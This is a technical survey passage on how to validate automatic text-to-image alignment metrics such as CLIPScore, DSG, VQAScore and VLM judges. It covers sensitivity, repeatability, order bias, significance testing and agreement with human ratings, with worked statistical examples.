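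CLIPScore does less well when tested against human ratings. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) correlated metrics with human ratings for T2I-CompBench++, a set of prompts about attributes, numbers and combinations of objects, and CLIPScore was never among the top metrics. This doesn't contradict the error graphs. If a score's typical level shifts from prompt to prompt, its correlation with ratings across many prompts falls, but the shift doesn't affect T2IScoreScore, which compares images only within a prompt. CLIPScore may well be better at comparing images for the same prompt than images for different prompts.

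T2IScoreScore has no human baseline, so nobody knows how close to 100% a careful person would get when rating one image at a time. Its annotators knew they were ranking images by errors, but the metrics' inputs did not include this information. The generated images come from DALL-E 2 and versions of Stable Diffusion up to SDXL, and current generators probably make subtler mistakes.

### Correlations with the wording of the prompt

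Another way to test whether a score tracks its target property is to check what else it varies with, without altering the images. Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, did this for CLIPScore, TIFA, DSG and VPEval. In VPEval, a language model writes a small program for each prompt that calls tools such as an object detector and a question answering model. The researchers took captions from two collections of captioned photographs, COCO and Winoground, and scored the photographs along with images from four generators. For COCO, they had 11,525 images per generator.

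On COCO, the question-based scores fell as prompts got longer. Their correlations with prompt length varied by image source, from −0.74 to −0.94 for DSG, −0.69 to −0.86 for VPEval and −0.45 to −0.74 for TIFA. CLIPScore's ranged from −0.10 to 0.50. The question-based scores also fell, less steeply, as prompts became harder to read or more grammatically complex. Ross and colleagues compared these results with those for three "visual" properties: how concrete the prompt's words are, how easily they call up a mental image, and what share of them name an object class in the ImageNet-21k dataset. For concreteness and mental imagery, every correlation on COCO was between −0.06 and 0.12. They infer that the metrics may make too little use of visual information.

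That inference fails because all three "visual" properties are computed from the words of the prompt. Concreteness, for instance, is the average of published ratings for those words, so a perfect picture of three red apples and a picture of an empty table get the same value if the prompt is the same. The near-zero correlations therefore show only that the scores don't depend on how concrete the prompt's vocabulary is, which is not a flaw in an alignment metric. A test of whether a metric uses the image has to vary the image.

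Ross and colleagues most likely calculated the correlations with prompt length after averaging the scores of all prompts of the same length, which leaves only a few dozen points. That would explain why they don't mark CLIPScore's correlation of 0.29 with length on photographs as statistically significant, but do mark a correlation of 0.04 with concreteness. Over 11,525 independent images, a correlation of about 0.02 would be significant. Averaging also removes noise, so the correlation of −0.94 with length probably overstates how closely a single image's score follows the length of its prompt, and it isn't comparable with the tiny correlations for concreteness.

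Longer prompts are harder to draw, so a good metric should score images generated from them lower. Ross and colleagues recognise this possibility. But difficulty can't explain the results for photographs, because people wrote those captions to describe what was already there, and a longer caption is no less true. Scores on photographs still correlate with caption length at −0.74 for DSG and −0.76 for VPEval, which is the study's best evidence of a real fault. The question writer or the answering model apparently makes more mistakes when a caption has more detail.

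A similar problem affects comparisons between image sources. On the Winoground captions, CLIPScore gave the photographs an average of 21.5, the same as images from GLIDE, the weakest of the four generators.

### Yes-bias and the missing image

Another weakness of question-based metrics is that their expected answers are predictable. Ross and colleagues generated questions from the COCO captions and found that the right answer to yes/no questions was "yes" 99.7% of the time for TIFA, 99.2% for VPEval and 100% for DSG. They point out that a program that always printed "yes" would do very well. For multiple-choice questions, the right answer came first in about 94% of cases. Question answering models tend to say "yes" and pick the first option anyway, so they can get high marks while making little use of the image.

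They then altered the metrics in four ways:

- With a random image in place of the right one, every score dropped sharply.
- With the words of the questions or captions in random order, every score dropped, and CLIPScore's dropped the least.
- With CLIP choosing the answers in place of the question answering model, scores fell about as much as they did with shuffled words.
- With a language model that never saw the image, scores came out only a little lower than with the real answering model.

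Ross and colleagues take the last result to mean that the visual part may not be strictly necessary. They draw a similar lesson from the number of questions per prompt, which correlates at −0.92 or stronger with the scores on COCO. But a model that never sees the image must return the same score for every image made from a prompt, so however high its average, it can't compare two generators on the same prompts. The real metrics can make this comparison. For example, DSG gave GLIDE an average of 55.4 and the best generator 81.5 on the same COCO captions. The questions depend only on the caption, so this 26-point gap must come from the images.

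Yes-bias still makes the score fall less than it should, because an answering model that tends to answer "yes" will overlook some missing objects and wrong colours. The test with random images can't detect this, because a random image matches almost nothing in the prompt. A near miss, such as an image of two apples when the prompt specifies three, is a much harder test of the same tendency.

Ross and colleagues also found that TIFA, VPEval and DSG correlate moderately to strongly with one another, and suggest that they may be interchangeable. But *JoLT* (2026), a paper on generating large images in tiles, compared nine alignment metrics over 200 prompts and concluded that they "measure substantially different constructs". Neither result settles whether the metrics measure the same property. Scores that all fall with prompt length will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Noise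 and a narrow range of image quality can also make two measures of the same property correlate weakly.

### Sensitivity and stability

A simpler pair of measures needs only two altered versions of each output, one worse and one equally good. *AutoMetrics* defines them, for N outputs and scores on a common scale, as

sensitivity = share of the N outputs for which s_worse < s_orig

stability = 1 − average of |s_orig − s_same|

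where s_orig is the score of the original, s_worse that of the degraded version and s_same that of the version with equal quality. In *AutoMetrics*, a language model devised ways to make texts worse, and a fixed set of edits such as rephrasing and reordering was meant to leave quality alone. Sensitivity ranged from 81.0% to 97.8% over three tasks, against 50% for random scores. All the tasks involved text, but the formulas apply to images without any change.

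Neither measure is much use alone. A score that returns 0.7 for everything has perfect stability and zero sensitivity. The score that ranks the apple pictures by looks first and uses errors only to break ties has 100% sensitivity, because adding an error to a picture always lowers it, yet it depends mostly on looks. When it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an added error lowers it by only 1/7, but replacing a handsome picture with an equally accurate dull one lowers it by 4/7, so its stability is about 0.43.

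How stable a metric looks also depends on its scale. If all its values lie between 0.2 and 0.4, it can't move by more than 0.2, so it looks stable whatever it measures. A safer test compares the average movement after a harmless change with the average fall after a real error. The harmless change moves the looks-first score four times as far as the real error does.

Whether a change to an image is harmless depends on the target property. Softer light is harmless if the target is prompt match, but it may matter a lot if the target is preference. Some testers edit a person's apparent age or gender and expect the score to stay the same. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) instead uses changes that viewers can't see, which is closer to a test of repeatability.

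### Preference models, VLM judges and newer tests

T2IScoreScore left out preference models. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-BENCH*, tested several of them on pairs of images in which one is better for a reason that people can verify. For prompt match, a VLM picked candidate pairs from three public datasets and people checked them. For image quality, Chen and colleagues damaged good images by repainting a hand, face or other body part with an inpainting model, or by adding blur. The share of pairs that each model got right, leaving out near-ties, was:

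| Model | Prompt match | Distortion and blur |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.5% | 68.4% |
| ImageReward | 64.7% | 81.8% |
| PickScore | 64.6% | 89.6% |
| HPS-v2.1 | 70.1% | 93.5% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 52.7% | 92.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13b | 51.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 98.7% |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0% | 96.7% |

The aesthetics predictor is a useful control because it scores looks alone, and its accuracy on prompt match is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The image that matched the prompt better was therefore not usually the prettier one, so looks alone can't explain the preference models' results on those pairs. The preference models track prompt match to some extent, but they detect damage much more consistently. The damaged pairs may be easier, but one would also expect this pattern from models trained on choices that depend heavily on looks.

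Counting near-ties as mistakes changes which score ranks higher on prompt match. HPS-v2.1 falls from 70.1% to 47.3%, while PickScore falls only to 58.8%. HPS-v2.1 puts images in the right order more often than PickScore, but by smaller margins.

*CROC* (Leiter, Asano and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole procedure. A language model writes two prompts that differ in one property, such as "a white sheep" and "a blue sheep", and a generator makes images for both. The metric passes if it scores a matching prompt and image above a mismatched combination. This method produced over a million prompt-image pairs with almost no human labelling.

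The generator may draw a white sheep when the prompt asks for a blue one, so Leiter and colleagues make five images per prompt and keep the one that the metric under test scores highest. In the version of the test that swaps the text, a metric that scores at random then passes 5/6 of the time (83%) instead of 50%, because the highest of five random scores beats a sixth five times out of six. They use this figure to rescale the results. They also built a smaller set of 560 prompts in categories that are hard for generators, and had people check 100 images for each prompt and remove those that didn't fit.

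Many metrics failed on prompts with a negation, such as "a person and no car". Every open-source metric tested got at least 24% of the cases about body parts wrong. In an early experiment, human annotators did better than the metrics on unexpected prompts. This suggests that some metrics favour images of ordinary things, a bias that a test set of ordinary scenes would not reveal.

These results partly update the findings from 2024. VQAScore, which T2IScoreScore didn't include, did best in most of the *CROC* settings, though ALIGNScore and another embedding-based metric beat it in some. On the human-checked set, the gaps between metrics were wider, and VQAScore with GPT-4o as its answering model came first. CLIPScore may therefore no longer match the best alternatives on difficult errors.

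The weakness of VLM judges has lasted longer, and stronger models have not removed it. VIEScore did badly on the error graphs when it used a small open model. *Seeing Isn't Believing*, from April 2026, introduced targeted errors into the outputs of image generators and of models that answer questions about images, and found that VLM judges often missed them, in some cases more than half the time. The judges had particular trouble with errors in spatial layout and in how objects combine. These are mostly errors of prompt match, and even GPT-4o got only 62.5% of the *MJ-BENCH* pairs for prompt match right, despite its near-perfect record on distortion.

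The evidence on preference models is older. *MJ-BENCH* predates HPSv3. *Evaluating the Evaluators* found ImageReward and HPS among the strongest metrics, but it compared them with human ratings and made no controlled changes to the images.

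## Testing whether a score repeats

A score can track its target well on average and still change when nothing relevant has changed. Testers can repeat the measurement in four ways to see how much the score varies, but only some of that variation comes from the score itself.

| What the tester does | What changes | Source of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the judge again on the same image file | nothing | the score |
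| Alters the image in a way nobody can see | pixel values | the score |
| Gets a new image from the same generator and prompt | the image | the generator, plus the score's noise |
| Uses a new set of prompts | prompts and images | the benchmark, plus both of the above |

In the last two rows, the score often should change. If a generator draws three apples from one random seed (the number that sets an image's starting noise) and two from another, a good alignment metric gives the two images different scores.

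### Running the same judge again

A deterministic reward model such as CLIPScore passes the first test trivially, as does a VLM judge that uses greedy decoding, meaning it always outputs the most probable next word. The test is therefore informative only for judges that sample their answers.

In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), several VLMs judged the same image pairs three times. On overall preference, Claude's three judgments differed in 1.27% of trials and Gemini's in 10.48%. Random choices would differ in 75%. On contrast alone, Gemini's figure was 2.54%, so repeatability depends on both the question and the model.

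Xiao and colleagues measured the correlation between two runs of 16 types of metric on summaries from 17 text generators. They call this metric stability in their framework, MetricEval. Most of the metrics were highly stable, but some of those that rely on a language model fell below 0.9, the conventional threshold for good reliability. The correlation was between the generators' average scores, each over 100 articles, so a metric can pass this test and still be too noisy to choose between two images. To check whether it can do that, one should correlate its scores for single images from the same prompt across two runs.

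### Invisible changes to the image

In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan took images from Stable Diffusion 3, the strongest of the four generators in their study, and added 1 to every pixel value below the maximum of 255. They checked some of the altered images by eye and couldn't tell them from the originals. The table shows how far the scores moved and, for rough comparison, the gap between the best and worst generators' average scores.

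| Metric | Average shift | Largest shift | Gap between generators | Average shift as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.44 | 10.36 | 14.92 | 3% |
| CLIPScore | 0.74 | 7.30 | 0.63 | 117% |
| DSG | 3.09 | 50.00 | 10.43 | 30% |

Zhang and Wan consider the average shifts of CLIPScore and DSG unacceptably large. CLIPScore is by far the most sensitive of the three metrics relative to the differences between generators. DSG shifts by the most raw points, but the three scales aren't comparable. Using the differences between generators is also imperfect, because it compares the shift in a single image's score with a gap between averages. It would be better to compare the shift with the usual spread of scores among images for one prompt, but Zhang and Wan don't report that spread.

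When a prompt has only two questions, one changed answer moves the DSG score by 50 points, which also makes DSG's largest shift less surprising. VQAScore's largest shift is harder to explain because its scale is continuous. Its score for a picture of a green hot rod sculpture fell from 43.85 to 33.49, although the picture had not visibly changed.

These figures don't give the direction of the shifts, so the shifts could be noise, which would mostly cancel over 1,000 images, or a bias for or against slightly brighter pixels.

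Scores can also change after visible edits that leave the content the same. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested five caption-scoring metrics, including CLIPScore and a deterministic language-model judge, using flips, light rotations and changes of phrasing. Scores changed by about 6 to 9% on average. For systems whose scores were only 0.7% apart, the ranking reversed in up to 37% of cases.

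### New images from the same generator

Zhang and Wan also had the four generators make images for 1,000 captions from the COCO collection, using three seeds. VQAScore ranked the generators in the same order each time. CLIPScore swapped third and fourth place with one seed, and DSG swapped second and third. The table shows the leads in the closest pairs, with a minus sign where the order reversed.

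| Lead, in points | Seed 42 | Seed 3407 | Seed 5096 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, SDXL over PixArt | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| CLIPScore, PixArt over SD 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| DSG, PixArt over SDXL | 0.84 | 0.49 | −0.45 | 0.29 |
| VQAScore, PixArt over SDXL | 0.41 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Zhang and Wan conclude that a metric whose ranking changes with the seed can't be trusted. They anticipate the objection that the generators were nearly tied, and answer that narrow margins can't fully explain the changes. With seed 3407, CLIPScore puts PixArt 0.13 points ahead of SD 1.5 and SDXL 0.10 points ahead of PixArt, yet only PixArt and SD 1.5 swap places when the seed changes.

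But 0.13 is a single draw. Over all three seeds, PixArt leads SD 1.5 by an average of 0.05 points and SDXL leads PixArt by 0.12, so the pair that swaps ranks is the closer one. Near-tied generators should swap, because the images differ from seed to seed. If two generators are equally good, even a perfect error counter won't rank them in the same order on all three seeds 75% of the time.

VQAScore's stable ranking is only weak evidence in its favour, because two tied generators would keep the same order over three seeds a quarter of the time by chance. A consistent bias, such as the beauty score's preference for attractive pictures, would also keep the order stable.

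### A significant lead and an even chance of winning

With seed 3407, VQAScore gives PixArt an average of 87.16 and SDXL 86.01. A paired t-test, which compares the two generators prompt by prompt, finds this lead statistically significant. Yet PixArt has the higher score on only 49% of the prompts and SDXL on 50%. Zhang and Wan find this shocking, but averaging over many prompts can reveal a lead that barely shows on a single one, as it did for generators A and B earlier. The test statistic is

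t = d / (s / √n)

where d is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of prompts. The result is significant at the usual level when t exceeds about 1.96. With 1,000 prompts, d needs to be only 0.062 times s. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a generator with that lead wins on 52.5% of prompts.

PixArt's share is below 50% because the differences are not symmetrical. Suppose SDXL scores 1 point higher on 51 of 100 prompts and PixArt scores 4 points higher on the other 49. PixArt loses more often but leads by 1.45 points on average. This probably happens when both generators do well on most prompts, with tiny differences between them, and one fails badly on a few.

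The t-test compares average scores, while the win share is the percentage of prompts on which a generator scores higher. The average matters to someone choosing a generator for thousands of images, at least if a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Someone who needs one picture may care more about the win share, and in this comparison the choice of generator would hardly matter to them. The gap between Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL is much larger, about 4.5 points, but SDXL still scores higher on 40% of prompts.

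### New prompts and the standard error of measurement

Xiao and colleagues measure the effect of the choice of test items with a coefficient they call metric consistency. It is Cronbach's alpha, a standard tool for school and psychological tests. For images, let Y_j be a generator's score on prompt j, J the number of prompts and X the generator's total score. Then

α = J / (J − 1) × (var(X) − sum of all var(Y_j)) / var(X)

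where each variance is across generators. If the prompts favour different generators in unrelated ways, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances and alpha is 0. If a generator that does well on one prompt tends to do well on the others, the totals spread further apart and alpha rises. For example, if all prompts have the same variance and any two correlate at only 0.05, alpha is 0.84 with 100 prompts and 0.98 with 1,000.

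Alpha is a lower bound on reliability if the errors on different prompts are unrelated. A bias that favours one generator on every prompt breaks this condition and makes the results agree across prompts, so a score that favours glossy images can have excellent consistency.

Reliability coefficients have no units, but one can convert them into an error on the score's own scale:

standard error of measurement = s × √(1 − reliability)

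Here s is the standard deviation of the generators' scores. Xiao and colleagues calculate the standard error for METEOR, which compares a text with a reference text. The 17 generators' scores had a standard deviation of 0.38 and METEOR's consistency was 0.966, so the standard error is 0.38 × √0.034, or about 0.07. They advise treating a gap of less than 0.07 between two generators as of limited interest.

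That is a sensible minimum, but a gap slightly above 0.07 isn't convincing either, because 0.07 is the error in one generator's score and a comparison involves two. If their errors are independent, the error in the difference is √2 × 0.07, or about 0.10. A gap must then be about 0.19 to be significant at the usual 95% level, which is half the standard deviation of all the generators' scores.

The standard error also transfers between studies more easily than the coefficient. If a tester kept only generators of similar quality, so that s fell to 0.10 while the error stayed at 0.07, METEOR's reliability would drop from 0.966 to about 0.51 without any change in the metric.

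### Rating single images or comparing pairs

A judge that rates images one at a time has to apply the same standard for a 7 out of 10 each time, whereas a judge that sees two images only has to choose between them. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes comparisons more repeatable. They ran Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open VLM, five times on each pair of images with each method, separate ratings and direct comparison. They converted all the results to "A is better", "B is better" or "tie" and used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, to measure how well the runs agreed.

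| Test set | Separate ratings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| EditScore-Bench | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| ImgEdit | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| GEdit-Bench | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Comparison helps by a similar amount on every set, but much noise remains, especially on the last three sets, which contain edited images. Ties may account for some of the improvement. On EditScore-Bench, the judge gave both images the same rating in 23.5% of pairs, and a small change in either rating would make one image the winner.

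Comparison also raised the judge's agreement with human choices, from 49.1% with separate ratings to 60.5% on GenAI-Bench's text-to-image pairs, and from 58.3% to 83.7% on EditScore-Bench. But separate ratings lose points for every tie. Settling the ties on EditScore-Bench by coin toss would have raised the separate ratings' score to about 70%, so nearly half of the 25-point gain there comes from forcing the judge to choose. UnifiedReward, a reward model trained from the same VLM, fell from 75.0% to 73.3% on EditScore-Bench when it compared images directly, which is an exception to the advantage that Li and colleagues describe as universal.

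When Li and colleagues ranked whole generators, rankings from separate ratings correlated at 0.36 with LMArena, a public leaderboard based on human votes, while rankings from comparisons correlated at 0.86. But the two rankings used different judges. GPT-4.1 gave the separate ratings, most of which Li and colleagues took from other papers, and Qwen3-VL 8B made the comparisons. The correlations also rest on only seven image editing models, and leaving out GPT Image 1 raises them to 0.54 and 0.94. Rankings from comparisons probably do match LMArena more closely, but the size of the difference is very uncertain, and some of it may come from the change of judge.

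### The order of the images

When a judge compares images instead of rating them separately, it may favour one for its position, so the result can change with the order. This bias repeats when the tester reruns the judge with the images in the same order.

*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) had a VLM with 4 billion parameters pick the best of three or four images for each of 300 prompts, showing it each set in three rotated orders. Decoding was greedy, so sampling played no part. The judge picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, against 27.8% expected by chance, and its choice changed with the order on 59.7% of prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, people had rated its choices only 0.039 higher on average than a random pick from the same images. A majority vote over the three orders raised this margin to 0.065 but required three times as many calls.

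A version of the judge with 8 billion parameters picked the first image in 27.3% of calls, so it had almost no overall preference for that position. But the order of the images still acted as noise, and the judge's choice changed on 43% of prompts. Counting how often the judge picked each position would not, by itself, have revealed this.

Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports how often three judges agreed with people on image pairs from HPDv3, a large set of human preferences, first in the benchmark's order and then with the images swapped.

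| Judge | Benchmark order | Swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 49.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% | 76.6% |

Each judge must have changed its choice on at least 30% of the pairs. Gaps this large also imply that the benchmark usually puts the preferred image in the same position. Otherwise, favouring one position would help about as often as it hurt in either order. Testing only the benchmark's order would overstate these judges' accuracy by 15 to 17 points.

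These results seem to contradict Seo's, in which the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, showed almost no preference for the first position. The tasks differed in the number of images, the prompts and the instructions, so a judge's order effect probably depends on the whole set-up. In another test, *EditReward* (2025) found a gap of only 5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reward models trained to compare can also be sensitive to order. According to *AesRM* (2026), one such model, UniRM, reversed its preference on 10% of the pairs in one video benchmark and 30% in another when the order changed.

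To control for image order, Li and colleagues run each comparison twice, with the images swapped the second time, and record a tie if the answers conflict. This removes the effect of a consistent preference for one position but may discard information. Seo kept only the choices that were the same in all three orders. This filter helped with the 4B judge, whose rejected choices were worse than random, but the 8B judge's rejected choices were still clearly better than random. Requiring a second judge to agree can make the results worse. On the 59 prompts where the 4B judge and a weaker one agreed, their choices were worse than random, probably because both favoured the early positions.

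### What to repeat and how to report it

How best to use a fixed number of judge runs depends on what the score is for. Suppose a tester compares two generators on n prompts, with m images per prompt from each generator and k judge runs per image. The average difference then has a variance of

P / n + G / (n × m) + E / (n × m × k)

where P is the variance of the true lead from prompt to prompt, G is the variance from drawing new images and E is the variance from judge noise. With invented values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, three plans that each take 1,000 judge runs per generator compare as follows.

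| Plan | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one image each, one run each | 0.032 |
| 200 prompts, five images each, one run each | 0.058 |
| 200 prompts, one image each, five runs each | 0.068 |

Adding new prompts reduces all three terms, so it is the best use of the budget when ranking generators, provided that the prompts aren't near-copies of one another. When picking a single image, there are no other prompts to average over, so it is worth scoring each image several times and, if the judge compares images, showing them in several orders.

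The tester still needs some repeats to estimate the noise. Scoring each of 200 images twice gives a decent estimate, which is the standard deviation of the differences between the two runs, divided by √2. Repeating a whole benchmark a few times gives a much less precise estimate. *MultiBanana* (2025), a benchmark for images that combine several reference pictures, reports standard errors over three judge seeds. But with normally distributed noise, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values extends from about half the estimate to six times it.

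The tester can reuse the same 200 images for the pixel test, ideally with several harmless changes, such as brightening the image or saving it in another format. The tester should report both the average signed shift and the average absolute shift in score, next to the usual spread of scores for one prompt. If the judge compares images, the tester should show it every pair in both orders, then report the share of choices that changed and how often it picked each position.

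A result for two generators might then read: "A leads B by 0.8 points (95% interval 0.2 to 1.4; 1,000 prompts, one image each) and scores higher on 53% of prompts. Rerunning the judge on the same image gives a standard error of 2 points, and images for the same prompt typically differ by 6 points."

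## Measuring agreement with human judgement

A score that tracks its target property and gives consistent results may still rank images differently from the way people do. To measure agreement, a tester collects people's judgements of a set of images and compares the scores with them. The tester first has to make several choices that can each change the result: what to ask the raters, how many should rate each image, whether they rate images singly or in pairs, how to count ties and which statistic to report.

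### What to ask raters

Suppose generators A and B make images for prompts such as "three red apples on a blue plate". Half of A's images are perfect and the other half leave out the plate. Every image from B has one small error, such as two apples instead of three. Careful raters could reach three different verdicts on the same images.

| Question | A | B | Better generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image match the prompt? (share of "yes") | 50% | 0% | A |
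| Which words of the prompt does the image get right? (average share) | 75% | 83% | B |
| Which of these two images matches better? (share of wins) | 50% | 50% | neither |

In the second row, an image without a plate fails to match three of the six main words ("on", "blue" and "plate"). None of the raters has made a mistake. DSG returns the share of correct details, so its score would agree with the ratings from people who checked words but not with the plain yes-or-no ratings.

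*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles et al., 2024) compares four templates for collecting human judgements: a rating scale, word-by-word marking, yes/no questions about details, and side-by-side comparison. The study gathered more than 100,000 annotations of images from four generators. Using several templates lets a tester check whether a metric's good result depends on the template used.

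The wording of a questionnaire also affects how much raters agree. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rate 200 captioned images, half of them photographs and half from Stable Diffusion, using two versions of a five-point questionnaire, one with generic labels and one with more precise ones. The precise version raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement defined below, from 0.07 to 0.26 for prompt match and from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity. Clearer labels probably explain the first improvement. The second is harder to interpret because the generic version asked about overall quality, while the precise one asked whether the image looked real or AI-generated, which people may find easier to agree on.

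### Who rates, and how many

Otani and colleagues also varied which crowdworkers could take part. Workers who needed only a long record of approved tasks rated the fidelity of Stable Diffusion's images at 3.81 out of 5 on average, with an alpha of 0.11. Workers with the platform's "Masters" status rated it at 2.65, with an alpha of 0.53. The two groups rated photographs about equally, at 4.78 and 4.58, so the measured gap between real and generated images was roughly two points with Masters and one point with the other workers.

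Few papers give readers enough detail to spot such effects. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation and found 20 with a human evaluation. Of these, 18 gave the number of images, four gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

To find how many ratings an image needs, one study collected 60 for each of 13 photographs and 13 Stable Diffusion images, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. With only a few ratings per image, Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher than the photographs on prompt match. The study gives the minimum number of prompts as more than 100 in one place and more than 500 in another. No fixed minimum can suit every comparison, because halving the gap between two generators roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it.

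### Ratings, pairs and ties

Most of the surveyed papers used comparisons. Raters chose the best of several images in ten papers, ranked images in nine, and used a rating scale in three. Raters find comparisons easier than ratings and tend to make them more consistently. But an image can win a comparison because its rival is bad, and results from different papers can't be combined unless the papers share a baseline. Otani and colleagues chose ratings to avoid these problems, although ratings are noisier.

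Either format can produce ties, because raters may find two images equally good or a coarse score may give both the same value. The tester can drop tied pairs, give half credit for them or count them as errors. This choice matters most for question-based metrics and VQAScore, whose values often cluster near the maximum, as Kasaei and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Evaluators*.

### Four statistics for the same ratings

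Pairwise accuracy is the share of image pairs that the score puts in the same order as people do. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, compares the score's ranking of the whole set with the human ranking. Neither requires the score and the human ratings to use the same scale.

Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give exactly the same rating, after allowing for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

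Here p_o is the share of images with identical ratings, and p_e is the share expected if each rater used each rating as often as they actually did but assigned the ratings to images at random. The basic version treats a 4 against a 5 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 against a 5.

Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For numerical ratings, D_o is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same image, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, so it is convenient for crowdsourced data. Both kappa and alpha are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

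The table compares three invented judges with people on six images made from one prompt. Pairwise accuracy leaves out the two pairs that people tied and counts the judge's own ties as errors.

| Rater | Ratings of the six images | Pairwise accuracy | ρ | κ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | | | | |
| Generous judge | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 100% | 1.00 | −0.29 | 0.61 |
| Erratic judge | 4, 2, 2, 3, 3, 1 | 31% | −0.52 | 0.54 | −0.50 |
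| Coarse judge | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 69% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The generous judge always rates one point higher than people do, so it orders every pair correctly but never gives the same rating. Its p_o is 0 and its p_e is 8/36, or 0.22, so kappa is −0.22 / 0.78, or −0.29. The one-point difference makes D_o 1, and D_e is 2.55, so alpha is 0.61.

The erratic judge has the highest kappa of the three because it matches the human rating exactly on four images. But it gives the worst image the highest rating and the best image the lowest, so it gets only 4 of the 13 pairs right.

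The coarse judge orders nine pairs correctly and gives tied scores to the other four. Its accuracy is 69% if ties count as errors, 85% if they get half credit and 100% if the tester drops them.

The right statistic depends on how the scores will be used. For picking the best image from a batch, the generous judge is ideal and the erratic one is worse than useless, and pairwise accuracy and ρ reflect this. For rejecting every image below 3 out of 5, exact ratings matter, and the generous judge would let through two images that people rated 2.

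### Pooling across prompts

All six images in that example had the same prompt, but testers often pool images from many prompts into a single correlation. This can hide a score's ability to rank images within a prompt. For example, the Bradley-Terry rule allows a preference model to add a different offset for each prompt, so a model could reproduce the human ratings exactly except for adding 5 for a castle prompt and subtracting 5 for a fruit bowl prompt.

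| Prompt | Human ratings | Scores | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 |
| Fruit bowl | 3, 4, 5 | −2, −1, 0 | 1.00 |
| Both together | | | −0.41 |

Offsets lower the pooled correlation even when they are unrelated to how much people like the images. If the offsets have three times the variance of the ratings, a score that ranks images perfectly within every prompt has a pooled correlation of only 0.5.

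Pooling across prompts can also make a score look more accurate than it is. People tend to give lower ratings for prompt match when the prompt is hard to draw. A score that ignores the image and falls with prompt length would then correlate with their ratings across prompts, although it can't rank two images made from the same prompt. Testers can avoid both problems by calculating the statistic within each prompt and then averaging the results.

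*ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of a reversal, though it involves two automatic scores and the images are grouped by generator instead of by prompt. In this benchmark, six generators depict abstract concepts such as loyalty, and a VLM judge grades the images using a list of questions for each concept. Over all 2,700 images, this grade correlated at −0.35 with a simpler measure, the similarity between image and concept in an embedding model. Within each generator, the correlation was weakly positive, between 0.06 and 0.23.

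### Correlations over a handful of generators

Some validations rank whole generators instead of individual images. When Xu and colleagues introduced ImageReward in 2023, they ranked six generators with it and with human raters. The two orders were identical, so their rank correlation (ρ) was 1.00. CLIPScore's order had a correlation of 0.60 with the human order.

Six generators can be ordered in 720 ways, so ImageReward's perfect match was almost certainly not luck. The comparison with CLIPScore is much less certain. A random order would reach a ρ of 0.60 or more about one time in eight, and CLIPScore would have reached 0.94 if its order had differed from the human one by a single swap of neighbours. A perfect order of generators also isn't good evidence about single images, where noise doesn't average out, or about which property the score tracks.

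Adding one generator can change such a correlation considerably. Otani and colleagues compared CLIPScore with human ratings of prompt match for four generators, and the averages for each generator give a ρ of 0.74. They also collected human ratings and CLIPScores for real photographs. People rated the photographs highest, but two of the generators had higher CLIPScores, and including the photographs lowers ρ to 0.56.

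### The human ceiling

The human ceiling is the highest agreement with human ratings that one can expect from a score, given how far people agree with one another. For a correlation, the attenuation formula puts the ceiling at the square root of the ratings' repeatability if the score has no noise. If two raters correlate at 0.62, the ceiling against a single rater is √0.62, or 0.79. A score can exceed the 0.62 correlation between raters because both raters are noisy and the score may not be.

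The ceiling varies widely between test sets. With three raters per image, Otani and colleagues found an alpha for prompt match of 0.48 on COCO captions, 0.40 on PartiPrompts and 0.19 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. If alpha roughly equals the repeatability of one rating, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a repeatability of 0.73, 0.67 and 0.41 for the average of three. The ceilings are the square roots of these values, about 0.86, 0.82 and 0.64. A correlation of 0.6 would therefore be close to the ceiling on DrawBench but well below it on COCO.

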